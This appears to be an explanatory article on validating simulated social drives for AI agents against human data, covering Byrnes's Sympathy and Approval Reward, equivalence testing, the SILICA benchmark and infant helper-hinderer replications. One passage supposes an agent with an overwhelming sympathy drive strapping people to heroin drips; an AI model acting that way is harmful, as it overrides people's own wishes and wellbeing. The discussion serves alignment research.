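# Choosing human reference data to validate simulated social drives

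## Simulated social drives and why they need human data

A social drive, or social instinct, is an innate source of reward or aversion that responds to other individuals. Examples include feeling good when a friend is happy and wanting to be liked. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from harming people, some researchers want to build similar drives into artificial agents, hoping that the agents will come to care about people roughly as people care about one another. Nobody yet knows exactly what to build. One approach is to specify a candidate drive, put it into a simulated agent, let the agent learn, and check whether it then behaves as humans do. That check requires reference data, which are results from humans, or sometimes other animals, to compare with the agent's behavior. Which results are suitable depends on how such an agent works.

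### Reward functions, drives and learned values

The agents in question learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. At each time step *t* the agent receives information about its state, selects an action and gets a number, the reward *r*ₜ. Learning consists in finding a policy, a rule leading from states to actions, that makes the expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

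as large as possible. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so that later rewards count for less. The part of the agent that computes the reward is its reward function. It scores what happens as good or bad, and in doing so it trains the rest.

A programmer writes the reward function, and the agent develops preferences during training. Suppose a simulated animal gets reward for eating and often finds food under one tree. After a while it heads for the tree, even though the reward function doesn't include trees. The reward for eating is an innate drive, and the preference for the tree is a learned value, which the animal acquired from experience because of that drive.

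Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, divides the human brain in the same way. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he distinguishes a Learning Subsystem (the cortex, the striatum and some other areas), which starts from random settings and learns during life, from a Steering Subsystem (chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem), whose logic the genes specify. For example, one population of neurons in the hypothalamus appears to respond to undernourishment by producing the sensation of hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, and turning down fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. Byrnes expects similar small circuits to underlie social life. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, endorses this picture, but it remains largely one researcher's synthesis. Byrnes lists checking it carefully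 among his open problems, and accepts that if the picture is wrong, his programme for AI fails too.

The claim that a social drive is innate also needs an argument. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes (2025) argues that the drive to feel liked or admired is innate. He says children crave admiration from a very young age, even when they gain nothing from it. He thinks adults would be happier to learn that a film star secretly thinks highly of them than that a well-placed bureaucrat does. The desire seems to occur in every culture, but its strength varies widely between people, and it is apparently almost missing in some psychopaths. Pain and hunger also vary in this way, while a useful learned behavior would not. He adds that rodent studies have traced some innate social reactions to groups of neurons in the hypothalamus. Apart from the rodent work, this evidence is mostly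 everyday observation, and a desire that every culture encourages could look universal without being innate. The argument makes the drive plausible but doesn't establish how strong it is or what exactly triggers it, and a programmer needs to know both.

### Byrnes's proposal

Byrnes writes about "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns in much the way the brain does. He points out in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) that its source code will have a slot where programmers can put any reward function they like. If they choose badly, he expects the system not to care whether people live or die. He thinks today's language models avoid the worst of this because they learn largely by imitating human text and so pick up some human-like social behaviour. A brain-like agent would lack that source, so he argues in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard"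 discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) that it will have a drive for approval only if somebody programs one in, which nobody knows how to do yet.

His preferred response is to work out which innate drives lie behind human compassion and moral feeling, edit them, and install the edited set. He condenses the plan into a formula that he admits is somewhat oversimplified:

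appropriate innate social drives + appropriate life experience = an AGI with prosocial goals and values

Social drives and upbringing cannot substitute for each other. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in human families, with affection and firm rules, but the animals did not become anything like human children because they lack the drives on which a human upbringing acts. People who grow up in very different cultures presumably have much the same drives, yet they develop systematically different ideas of a good life.

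The two most important drives are Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) defines Sympathy Reward as the positive reward a person gets from thinking that someone they regard as a friend feels pleasure, and the negative reward from thinking that the friend feels displeasure. Approval Reward is the special case where the friend is thinking about that person, as in a conversation. It then extends to cases where the friend is absent and the person only imagines the reaction. Byrnes credits Approval Reward with producing status-seeking, blame avoidance, and the pride people take in following a norm when nobody is watching.

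These definitions fall short of a specification, meaning a description of a social drive exact enough to be programmed into an agent. The simplest one that could be built on them would be something like

reward = *k* × *f* × *e*

where *e* is the feeling the agent attributes to the other individual (above zero for pleasure, below it for displeasure), *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and *k* sets the strength. A friend in pain then yields a negative reward.

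The hard part is *e*. An agent learns its concepts of other people and their feelings during its lifetime, so neither a genome nor a programmer can specify in advance where those concepts will be in the learned model. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. His tentative solution starts from the fact that seeing someone else punched in the stomach activates some of the same learned patterns as being punched. A faint version of the observer's own cringe therefore reaches the Steering Subsystem, where a fixed circuit can react to it. Byrnes calls this faint signal a "transient empathetic simulation". The idea is a conjecture, which he supports partly by introspection and partly by saying he can't think of another mechanism.

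The right strength *k* is just as uncertain. In Byrnes's example, an agent with an overwhelming Sympathy Reward and nothing else might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, since that maximizes pleasant feeling. A vanishingly weak Sympathy Reward would have no effect. Byrnes infers that a workable range lies somewhere between, with Approval Reward as a counterweight, but concedes that its location is an open question. Human data can help because researchers can measure how much people will give up for one another, and a strength that reproduces this would at least be a reasoned starting value.

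However, Byrnes does not want a faithful copy of human nature. When *f* is negative, the same scheme produces what he calls Schadenfreude Reward, a pleasure in seeing enemies suffer, and Provocation Reward, which makes people want to pick fights. He would leave both out, most simply by never letting *f* fall below zero. He argues that an agent without spite could still oppose a bully through ordinary planning and sympathy for the victim. He also lists bloodlust, teenage angst and status-seeking among the things an AGI probably should not have. Leaving out status-seeking is awkward, since by his own account it grows out of the Approval Reward he wants to keep.

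Byrnes himself has doubts about removing drives. If an agent perceives other people's emotions through its own, removing an emotion may impair its perception of that emotion in others, and he allows that some spite may have to remain, at a very low level or during training. He had earlier raised the possibility that the sense of fairness develops from the same innate reactions as jealousy, in which case removing one would mean losing the other. Either way, an agent with some drives removed will differ from people by design, and any comparison with them has to allow for that.

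These agents will also differ from people in unintended ways. Byrnes expects that they will "almost definitely" fall outside the human distribution, the range over which people vary. They are unlikely to grow up in a human body, in a human community, at human speed. The reverse-engineering will probably be incomplete; he suggests that we can realistically hope to understand the 20 per cent of the circuitry that accounts for 80 per cent of the behaviour. An AGI might also have ten times more simulated neurons than a human skull could hold, and he does not claim to know how that would affect its motives. If an agent were inside the human range in every respect, whatever is true of people would be true of it, and human data would be enough. Since it will not be, someone has to understand how drives and experience combine, and reason from that understanding. A good match with human results can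 support the claim that a specification has captured something about a human drive, but it cannot show that a powerful agent with that drive is safe. Byrnes doubts that tests in a closed environment could show this by themselves.

### Simulations so far

In 2022, three members of an effective altruism group in Hamburg started the aintelope project to implement Byrnes's framework in a toy world. They collected more than 60 candidate instincts and hoped to show that a few of them are enough to shape prosocial behaviour. According to the *aintelope project update* (2024), volunteers did all the work until September 2023, when the Foresight Institute began funding two members for six months. By then the team had a simulated savanna and had worked on agents with several instincts at once. The update doesn't compare the agents' behaviour with human behaviour or report any results that would allow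 a comparison.

Yoshida and Man (2025), who are outside this group, ran a more developed experiment in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. They gave agents a simulated body with an energy level to maintain and tested when one agent would feed another. Their simplest set-up imitates experiments in which brown capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food; the other, the Partner, has none and cannot act. Each is in a High or a Low energy state, and a High state drops to Low with probability 0.1 at every step. The Possessor either eats, which restores its own energy, or passes the food, which restores the Partner's. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

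The reward is proportional to the fall in a quantity *D*, which measures how far the body is from its desired state. ("Drive" is Yoshida and Man's name for *D*; it is a measure of need and not yet a social drive.) For a Possessor with no concern for the Partner, *D* is about 0.05 when its energy is High and 3.0 when it is Low. Eating is then always the best action. The social drive enters through one added term:

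*D* = *D*(Possessor) + *w* × *D*(Partner), with *w* = 0.5

Rescuing the Partner from the Low state now lowers *D* by about 1.5, half of what the Possessor gains by restoring itself.

Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. One could not observe the Partner's state, and another could observe it but had a reward that did not depend on it. Neither learned to share. The other two had the coupled reward, and only one of them could observe the Partner's energy, but both kept the pair alive for long stretches. The pattern held in two environments where the agents had to move around and carry the food. In a further test, the Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy from an outward "expression". It first learned to read its own expressions and then applied that skill to the Partner, which is similar to Byrnes's idea that people use their own feelings to understand other people's.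 In the grid world, pairs lasted 2,812 steps on average when the Possessor had both this training and the coupled reward, against 342 when it could read the Partner but lacked the coupled reward.

Yoshida and Man's own analysis shows that passing food never benefits an uncoupled agent, so the outcome of the food-sharing game almost follows from the set-up. The experiment does show that adding a single term to the reward function is enough to produce sharing in this game, and that without that term, information about another's need does not produce it. It gives no reason to think that *w* is 0.5 in any living creature. Yoshida and Man, who had reported the same main finding in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), measured survival times and how often the Possessor passed food, but did not compare these figures with the capuchins' rate of sharing or with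 any human result.

### One behaviour, several possible drives

That comparison would require more than matching two numbers. A specification describes a drive, but a human participant's behaviour results from drive, upbringing and situation together, and a score cannot be separated into those three influences.

Byrnes describes a proud wine connoisseur named Bob, though he uses the example for another purpose. Bob may have become a connoisseur because he loves the taste of wine, or because the friends he admires think connoisseurship is wonderful. The first route begins with a nonsocial drive, while the second depends on Approval Reward from the start. Someone who recorded only how Bob talks about wine at dinner could not tell which route he took. Sharing, helping and refusing an unfair offer raise the same problem, even in young children. According to the essay *Endogenous alignment*, adults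 begin to teach children their values at around age one, with lessons such as saying "please" and not hitting, and the teaching works because children have instincts that make them teachable. By the time a child can follow an experimenter's instructions, drives and training have been interacting for years.

Conversely, agents with the same drive can behave differently, as in the capuchin game. Yoshida and Man's two coupled agents had the same reward function, but the one that could not see the Partner's energy passed food often and indiscriminately, while the one that could see it passed food more selectively, when the Partner's energy was low. An observer who measured concern by the rate of passing would have inferred different drives. So an agent with the right drive may fail to match the human figure because its simulated world differs from the participants' world. An agent may also match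 the figure with the wrong drive if its training history happens to compensate. Another risk is construct mismatch, where the human score measures a different property from the drive under test.

The candidate datasets deal with this problem in different ways. Studies of infants' preferences and of helping in toddlers and chimpanzees aim to observe behaviour before much upbringing or, in chimpanzees, without a human upbringing. Economic games tightly control the situation, fieldwork in many societies compares people with different upbringings, and studies of cooperation sort people into types. The other candidates are standard laboratory effects in adults, moral judgments, honesty and helping in ordinary life, and brain measurements, which might show the reward itself.

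## From a human measurement to a pass or fail for an agent

Each of these datasets records a score, but a specification describes an innate reward, and several steps separate the two. In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with another who has no say. The participant is born with certain drives, perhaps including Sympathy Reward. Twenty years of family, school and friendship act on those drives and leave learned values, such as a dislike of looking mean. In the laboratory, the participant reads the instructions, wonders who will find out, and gives away some of the money. The experimenter records the fraction given and averages it over all participants. A simulated agent goes through the same steps, from its reward function through training to dividing a simulated resource. The experimenter averages its results too, and someone then compares the two averages.

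The comparison is the last step, but the conclusion is about the drive, so whoever draws it has to reason backwards through every step. This is fairly easy for the agent, because the programmer knows the reward function and can replay the training. It is harder for the human, because the first thing the experimenter can observe is the behaviour, which several different drives could have produced.

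### Constructs

Psychologists met the same difficulty with tests of personality and intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Sympathy and fairness are constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports conclusions about the attribute, and it becomes a problem when nobody has a fully adequate measure to check the score against. A teacher can give the same pupils a multiple-choice spelling test and a dictation to find out whether the first can replace the second, but there is no equally adequate measure of sympathy to compare a new test with.

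Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Saying that X measures proneness to anxiety is an interpretation of that correlation, and X might instead measure academic ambition. In that case, the result should change when the threat is economic, and X should also be related to social class and career aims. If X is unrelated to those but correlates with an established anxiety scale and with friends' ratings of tenseness, the anxiety interpretation gains support. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that connects a construct to observations and to other constructs its nomological network. They argue that researchers can adopt a construct but never demonstrate that it is correct.

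A specification of a social drive describes part of such a network unusually precisely. The formula *k* × *f* × *e* from the previous section implies that an agent should give more when it attributes more distress to the recipient, and less when it likes the recipient less. A single average can't test either prediction, however accurate it is.

### Four kinds of construct mismatch

The score may depend on an ability the test isn't meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl mention a mathematics test on which students go wrong because they misread the questions, so a low mark is weak evidence about their mathematics. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with experiments on people who use AI tools, warns of two threats that also apply here. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in the score caused by something other than the construct.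 Construct underrepresentation means that the score covers only part of the construct. A helping task can suffer from both. The helper has to notice the problem, work out the other's goal and manage the movement, so an agent with a strong Sympathy Reward but poor vision would fail. The task also samples only one form of kindness.

Scores also reflect taught norms. Cronbach and Meehl discuss experiments in which people take a test under different directions, such as "tell the truth" or "make yourself look good to an employer". If the scores vary widely, they are a poor guide to how the person typically behaves. Following an older distinction, they say that a test is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning when coaching improves both test results and schoolwork, but a poor one when coaching improves only the test results. Similarly, a child who has learned to share while adults are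 watching may score as high on sharing as one whose upbringing has deepened a real concern for others. An agent with the same drive but no such lessons may score lower than both. The interpretation also depends on which drive the experimenter is testing, since generosity that disappears when nobody is watching is bad evidence for Sympathy Reward but quite good evidence for Approval Reward.

Other tasks measure how people judge or understand others, not how they act. In the "empathy" tests that Cronbach and Meehl criticize, a judge observes someone briefly and then predicts that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depend on how the judge perceives people in general, so they are not evidence of skill at reading particular individuals. Even a flawless test would measure how accurately the judge predicts the answers, not whether the judge cares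 about the person. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing game, information alone produced no sharing.

Finally, the agent may meet a different task from the human, even if both tasks have the same name. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare human tests of language models with a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Before anyone compares two groups, they say, the test must have measurement invariance:

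*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

Here *X* is the score, *ξ* the attribute, *g* the group and *F* the distribution of scores. Individuals with the same amount of the attribute must have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. A dictator game could easily violate this, because a human adult decides once after reading a page of instructions, while a reinforcement learner may need thousands of rounds to learn what its actions do. Money also has no value to the learner unless the programmer has linked it to a reward.

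In people *ξ* is hidden, but a programmer sets the strength *k* in a simulated agent, so experimenters can train copies at several values of *k*, including zero, and see whether the score changes. If it doesn't, the task can't test that drive in that agent. If it does, they have established the agent's half of the invariance but still have to argue for the human half.

### Calibration and held-out data

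Even without any construct mismatch, an agent's match with human data can be worthless as evidence if its programmer arranged it. Suppose an agent divides a sum of 1 and gives away a share *g*. Its reward is what it keeps minus a penalty for inequality:

*r* = (1 − *g*) − *α*(1 − 2*g*)²

For *α* above ¼, the reward is highest at *g* = ½ − 1/(8*α*). With *α* = 0.57 the agent gives 0.28, which is about the average that people give in dictator games. This agreement is circular because the programmer wrote a taste for equality into the reward function and then chose *α* to produce 0.28. A different *α* could have produced any other value below one half. The match therefore shows only that the learning algorithm works.

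Choosing *α* in this way is calibration, the adjustment of an agent's parameters until it matches a dataset. Calibration can supply a starting value, but a test needs held-out data, meaning data not used in the adjustment. Suppose every unit the agent gives is now worth three units to the recipient. The penalty becomes *α*(1 − 4*g*)², and with *α* still at 0.57 the agent should give about 0.195, less than before, because each unit given now reduces inequality more. People might instead give more, because their gift does more good. If they did, the specification would be wrong even though it fit the first game perfectly.

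Holding out a random part of the same dataset is too weak a precaution, because only a different game can distinguish an instruction that applies more widely from one that fits a single game. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) gives the example of a language model told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9. The model could reproduce human offers in a $20 dictator game, including held-out offers, but its instruction makes no sense when the sum is $5. An instruction such as "you are self-interested but fair" might fit the $20 game equally well and still apply to the $5 game.

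Manning and Horton carried out such a test with the 11–20 game, in which two players each request an amount from 11 to 20, receive it, and earn a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other. They calibrated agents on a few versions of the game, using instructions that described different depths of strategic reasoning. They defined 883,320 new games by varying the rules, drew 1,500 at random and recruited 4,500 people to play them. In the average game, the calibrated agents assigned people's choices 1.54 times the probability that the same language model assigned them without instructions.

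Success on held-out data may not extend to different situations. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied public goods games, in which group members choose how much to pay into a pot that is multiplied and shared equally. The researchers took behavioural profiles from people who had played 366 such games, gave them to a language model, and simulated 250 further games with new participants and new rules. They scored the simulations on a scale where 0 is an uninformed guess and 100 is about as close as a second human sample would come. Profiles containing one well-chosen feature, how sharply a person withdraws after others behave badly, scored 65.5, while the model alone scored −1.0. Profiles from a different game, the 11–20 game, scored −68.0 on the same public goods games, far worse than guessing.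 A held-out success therefore supports a specification mainly for situations like those in the held-out data. Na and colleagues add that a feature's predictive value does not establish that it measures a stable psychological trait, so construct validity remains a problem even when prediction is good.

### Equivalence testing

The experimenter must also decide how close the agent's result has to be to the human result. Researchers often treat the lack of a significant difference between machine and human averages as agreement. Sühr and colleagues use a result of that form as their example of a weak test. One reason it is weak is that a small or noisy sample will often fail to show a difference that exists. Equivalence testing instead requires evidence of agreement. The experimenter fixes an equivalence margin in advance, the largest difference from the human result that still counts as a match,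 and the agent passes only if the data exclude larger differences in either direction. To check this, the experimenter calculates the 90 per cent confidence interval, the agent's average plus and minus 1.645 standard errors, and confirms that all of it lies within the margin around the human result. The level is 90 per cent because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for giving too little and one for giving too much, each with a 5 per cent error rate.

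*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) sets human giving in the dictator game at 0.28 of the sum, with a margin of 0.05, so an agent passes only if its interval lies between 0.23 and 0.33.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average giving | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Standard error | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 90% interval | 0.294–0.326 | 0.224–0.356 |
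| Significantly different from 0.28? | Yes | No |
| Equivalent to 0.28? | Yes | No |

Agent B fails even though it is closer to the human average than Agent A, because its data are also compatible with average giving well outside the margin. It would pass with about 2.7 times as many runs if its average stayed at 0.29. Agent A passes although its difference from 0.28 is statistically significant. Simulated runs are easy to produce, and with enough of them almost any small difference becomes significant, so the verdict depends heavily on the margin. The margin must be chosen by judgement because it cannot be derived from statistics. Choosing 0.05 means judging that a difference of up to five hundredths of the sum, in either direction, does not matter for the question at hand.

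The example treats the human average of 0.28 as exact, which makes it easier for Agent A to pass. If that average had a standard error of 0.02, the interval for the difference between agent and humans would run from −0.007 to 0.067, and Agent A would fail too. An agent population can also match the human average while behaving differently. The average is 0.28 if everybody gives 0.28, but also if 56 per cent give half and the rest give nothing. Na and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to shift the scores in one distribution to turn it into the other.

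Some human averages are also too easy to match. Sühr and colleagues note that human averages on one personality test with a scale from 1 to 5 lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so a model that answers mechanically can come close to them. The researchers want tests that a wrong theory would probably fail.

### SILICA

Bin Tareaf applied equivalence tests to groups of language-model agents in August 2026, with a benchmark called SILICA. He ran twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 9,115 times in five environments. The environments were a repeated prisoner's dilemma (two players do well if both cooperate, but each gains by defecting), a public goods game, a set of bargaining games, the 11–20 game, and a naming game in which 24 agents must agree on a name. He deposited the human values and the margins publicly about three hours before the first run.

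| Measure | Human value | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, share contributed in round 1 | 0.50 ± 0.10 | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods, share contributed in round 10 | 0.15 ± 0.10 | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum game, average offer | 0.40 ± 0.05 | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator game, average giving | 0.28 ± 0.05 | 0 of 12 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, rate of cooperation | 0.20–0.50 | 0 of 12 |

The models often behaved like people at first and then diverged from them. Human contributions to a public good decline over the rounds, but seven of the eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start.

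Two much simpler programs that use no language did better on some of these measures. One contributes more when others contribute more, a rule that Bin Tareaf took from a human experiment. Its contributions fell from 0.48 to 0.07 of the endowment, much as human contributions do. The rule is therefore enough to produce the decline, but the match doesn't show which drive would lead a person to follow it. The other program, a Roth–Erev learner, repeats actions that have earned it high payoffs. It cooperated in 0.42 of prisoner's dilemma rounds, which is within the human range that all twelve language models missed. Matching the human cooperation rate is therefore nearly useless as evidence for a social drive, because a program that ignores everyone else's payoffs can do it.

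Bin Tareaf also changed details that should not matter. Swapping the order of the two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Formal changes like this significantly affected behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to the content of the instructions did so in 56 of 111.

Further tests changed the payoffs so that the published human result was no longer the profitable one. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points, and if the other rejects the offer, both normally get nothing. In the altered version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so a responder who cares only about points should refuse anything below 40. Bin Tareaf gave every model nine fixed offers, from 10 to 50 points. Only R1-Distill, the one model in the group with reasoning training, set the correct threshold. Two models moved their thresholds part of the way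 toward it, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three had no threshold in either version. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, getting 7 and 3 points less than it would have by rejecting them. Bin Tareaf regards this as a memorized boundary, since human responders conventionally refuse offers below about a third of the sum.

That reading suits an agent that should want only points. An agent with a social drive might reasonably accept 37, because by rejecting it the agent would gain 3 points and, if the proposer still got nothing, the proposer would lose 63. A test of a social drive that uses altered payoffs therefore needs a threshold worked out from the specification, rather than one that assumes the selfish answer is correct.

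SILICA grades claims as exploratory, robust or transferable. No finding reached transferable, the highest grade, and only the formation of naming conventions was graded robust. Bin Tareaf concludes that simulated societies support "exploratory claims and no more". His models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so this conclusion does not cover the strongest current systems. He did not include the grading scheme in the plan he deposited, and most of the human reference values come from Western university samples.

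### Agents that have read the results

Language models are trained on text that includes reports of these experiments. If a model offers 40 per cent in an ultimatum game, the offer alone does not show whether the model derived it from the situation or reproduced human results from its training text.

Altered payoffs are one way to separate the two. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends another, which is to paraphrase published test items and compare several parallel versions. This detects a model that has memorized the wording, but a model that has absorbed the general finding could apply it under any wording. Na and colleagues chose human studies posted after their models' reported knowledge cutoffs, though they acknowledge that the models could still draw on the older literature. Asking a model whether it recognizes the experiment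 can't replace such controls, because in SILICA a model's ability to name the experiment did not predict how it behaved.

A suspicious result can also come from the setup of the simulation rather than from memory. In SILICA's naming game, several models agreed on a name from the first interaction, and Bin Tareaf at first concluded that they were retrieving a known outcome. But all the agents had seen the same ten names in the same order. Five of the models had reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point his rule could detect. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent, those five needed 75 to 129 interactions. The agents still shared a preference for one name, but they now had to negotiate to agree on it.

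An agent that learns only inside a simulation cannot repeat published figures it has never read, but the people who build it know the literature. If they try forty reward functions and report only the one that gives 0.28, they have calibrated the agent by selection, and the dictator game can no longer test it. They can also build the answer into the environment, as largely happened in the food-sharing game. They should therefore fix the specification, the environment, the margin and the held-out datasets before the first run, and report every version they tried. They should also check whether language models play the agent's parents or playmates, because the agent can learn from them how people behave in published experiments.

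## Infant preferences for helpers over hinderers

Six-month-old babies have not yet been taught to share, so if they already favour individuals who help others, teaching is an unlikely cause and an innate drive becomes more plausible. *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), by the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, reported such a preference. Many laboratories have since run helper-hinderer studies, in which infants see a character helped by one individual and obstructed by another. The largest of these studies found no preference.

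### The hill experiment

The infants watched a climber, a red disc with eyes, at the foot of a hill. According to the paper's figure legend, which Bownds (2007) reprinted, the climber tries twice to climb the hill and falls back each time. On the third attempt, a helper bumps it up to the top or a hinderer bumps it down. The experimenters repeated both events until the infant was habituated, meaning its interest had dropped. Hamlin's usual criterion is that the infant looks half as long during the last three showings as during the first three. Someone then held out the helper and the hinderer, and the experimenters recorded which one the infant reached for.

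All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper, for a total of 26 of 28 infants (93 per cent). If each infant had chosen at random, at least 26 would choose the helper in only about one in 660,000 experiments. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and the dispute has mostly been about what the infants were responding to.

In one control by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, an inanimate object took the climber's place, and infants showed no preference between the character that pushed it up and the one that pushed it down. In another, which included a neutral character, infants preferred the helper to the neutral character and the neutral character to the hinderer, so they seemed both to like helpers and to dislike hinderers. In a passage Goldman quotes in *origins of morality puppet show style*, the researchers stress that the infant judges as an "unaffected, unrelated (and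 therefore unbiased) third party". *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* goes further and describes an innate moral core that would stay essentially intact throughout life and limit what later experience can change.

### Bouncing, gaze and failed replications

In 2012, Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out that the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top. Infants may enjoy the bouncing and reach for whichever character they associate with it. When Scarf's team made films in which the climber bounced at the bottom instead, after the hinderer had pushed it down, infants tended to choose the hinderer. When the climber bounced in both places, they had no clear preference.

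Hamlin replied that the climber in Scarf's films did not keep its eyes on the hilltop, so infants may not have understood that it wanted to get there. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015), she removed the bouncing and varied the climber's gaze. Infants favoured the helper when the climber looked towards its goal, but not when its eyes moved freely. The reply is reasonable, because helping requires a climber that is trying to climb, but it also means that the preference depends on a small detail of the puppet.

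Other laboratories then had trouble finding the preference. Salvadori and colleagues (2015) found no preference in two attempts with a different story, in which one character tries to open a box and another either helps or slams the lid. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, returned to the hill story, with more help from the original laboratory than earlier replicators had received. Hamlin and her colleague Brandon Woo supplied the animated films, in which the climber's eyes pointed to the top of the hill. Hamlin also watched recordings of the pilot sessions, suggested changes, and confirmed that the procedure was close enough to hers before the main testing began.

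In Schlingloff and colleagues' study, 16 of 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months chose the helper. The Bayes factor was 4.6 in favour of no preference, which is moderate evidence. It means that the data were 4.6 times as probable if infants choose at random as under an alternative that treated every rate of choosing the helper as equally likely. Woo and Hamlin had found that 23 of 32 infants chose the helper after seeing the same films, but samples of 32 are so small that the difference could be chance. Schlingloff and colleagues also showed the films a fixed number of times rather than until infants habituated, and looking time fell by only 22 per cent. However, infants whose looking time fell further were no more likely to choose the helper.

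Margoni and Surian's 2018 meta-analysis combined 26 published and unpublished studies of infants' choices between prosocial and antisocial characters, and found an overall preference for the prosocial ones. Hamlin and her collaborators tended to get larger effects than independent laboratories. Margoni and Surian also warned that negative results might be missing because researchers had not reported them. A meta-analysis can't correct either problem, since it averages whatever studies are available.

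### ManyBabies 4

Laboratories can avoid selective reporting by agreeing on a single procedure in advance and publishing whatever they find. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that jointly replicate findings about infants, did this for the hill experiment, and Hamlin helped lead the project. Lucca, Yuen, Wang and colleagues reported the results in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and included 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, in the analysis. In the social condition, 49.34 per cent chose the helper. In the nonsocial condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85 per cent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither percentage differed significantly from 50 per cent or from the other.

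The original paper added that infants who had habituated were more likely to choose the helper or the upward pusher than infants who had not, by 53.29 to 49.21 per cent (*b* = 0.70). Defenders of the effect could have used this, since it suggests that the preference appears once infants have watched enough. *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (2025) withdrew the claim but left the study's conclusions unchanged. The statistical model had coded the social condition as 1 and the nonsocial condition as 0, so the habituation coefficient of 0.70 described only infants who had watched an inanimate object. When Lucca and colleagues recoded the conditions as 0.5 and −0.5, the coefficient became the average over both conditions, which was 0.20, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.25 to 0.63. An average of 0.20 implies a coefficient of about −0.30 in the social condition,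 where habituated infants therefore chose the helper slightly less often than other infants did, if there was any difference.

Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference in the hill experiment is weaker than earlier estimates, absent, or later to develop. Michael Frank, a psychologist who took part in the project, discusses two explanations in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024). The early successes may have been false positives or the product of a confound, or the new films may have been unsuitable, for example because they were too fast. The project tested many infants but used only one set of films, and Frank notes that in other large replications the procedure affected results much more than the population did. He wants to keep both explanations open, but admits that the second is not comforting either, because a group of experts had designed the procedure specifically to show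 the effect.

A weak preference does not by itself explain the original result. If 55 per cent of infants chose helpers, a laboratory would see at least 26 of 28 infants do so about once in 67,000 attempts, and even at 65 per cent only about once in 1,400. So something else must have differed in the original laboratory. It could have been a better display or a cue unrelated to helping, such as the bouncing, but the later data do not show which.

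### Looking at helpers

If the hill films were the problem, another story might work better. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) used one in which a toy bear drops its ball and opens its arms to ask for it back. One rabbit always rolls the ball back, and another always runs off with it. The 24 infants watched at home over a video call. After four showings of each event, both rabbits appeared on the screen for 30 seconds while a recorded voice asked "Who do you like?" A coder timed the infant's looking without knowing which rabbit had helped. Infants looked at the helper for 10.06 seconds on average and at the hinderer for 6.58, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper.

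This result is clear, but the sample was small and the study came from the laboratory that discovered the effect. Independent evidence for the ball story is mixed. Schlingloff and colleagues report that Scola and colleagues found a preference in children from 12 to 36 months, while Shimizu and colleagues found a weaker one at 15 to 18 months and none in younger infants.

In their second experiment, Woo and colleagues made one rabbit slightly inconsistent. It acted the same way four times and the opposite way on the fifth, while the other rabbit always did the opposite of what the first usually did. The 48 infants still looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, by 12.01 seconds to 9.64 (*p* = 0.028). But that analysis treats the two looking times as independent, and they aren't, because an infant can't look at both rabbits at once. When Woo and colleagues instead analysed the share of looking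 time spent on the more helpful rabbit, it was 54 per cent, which was not significantly above half. In the third experiment, with 69 infants, the inconsistent act came first, and no analysis showed a preference.

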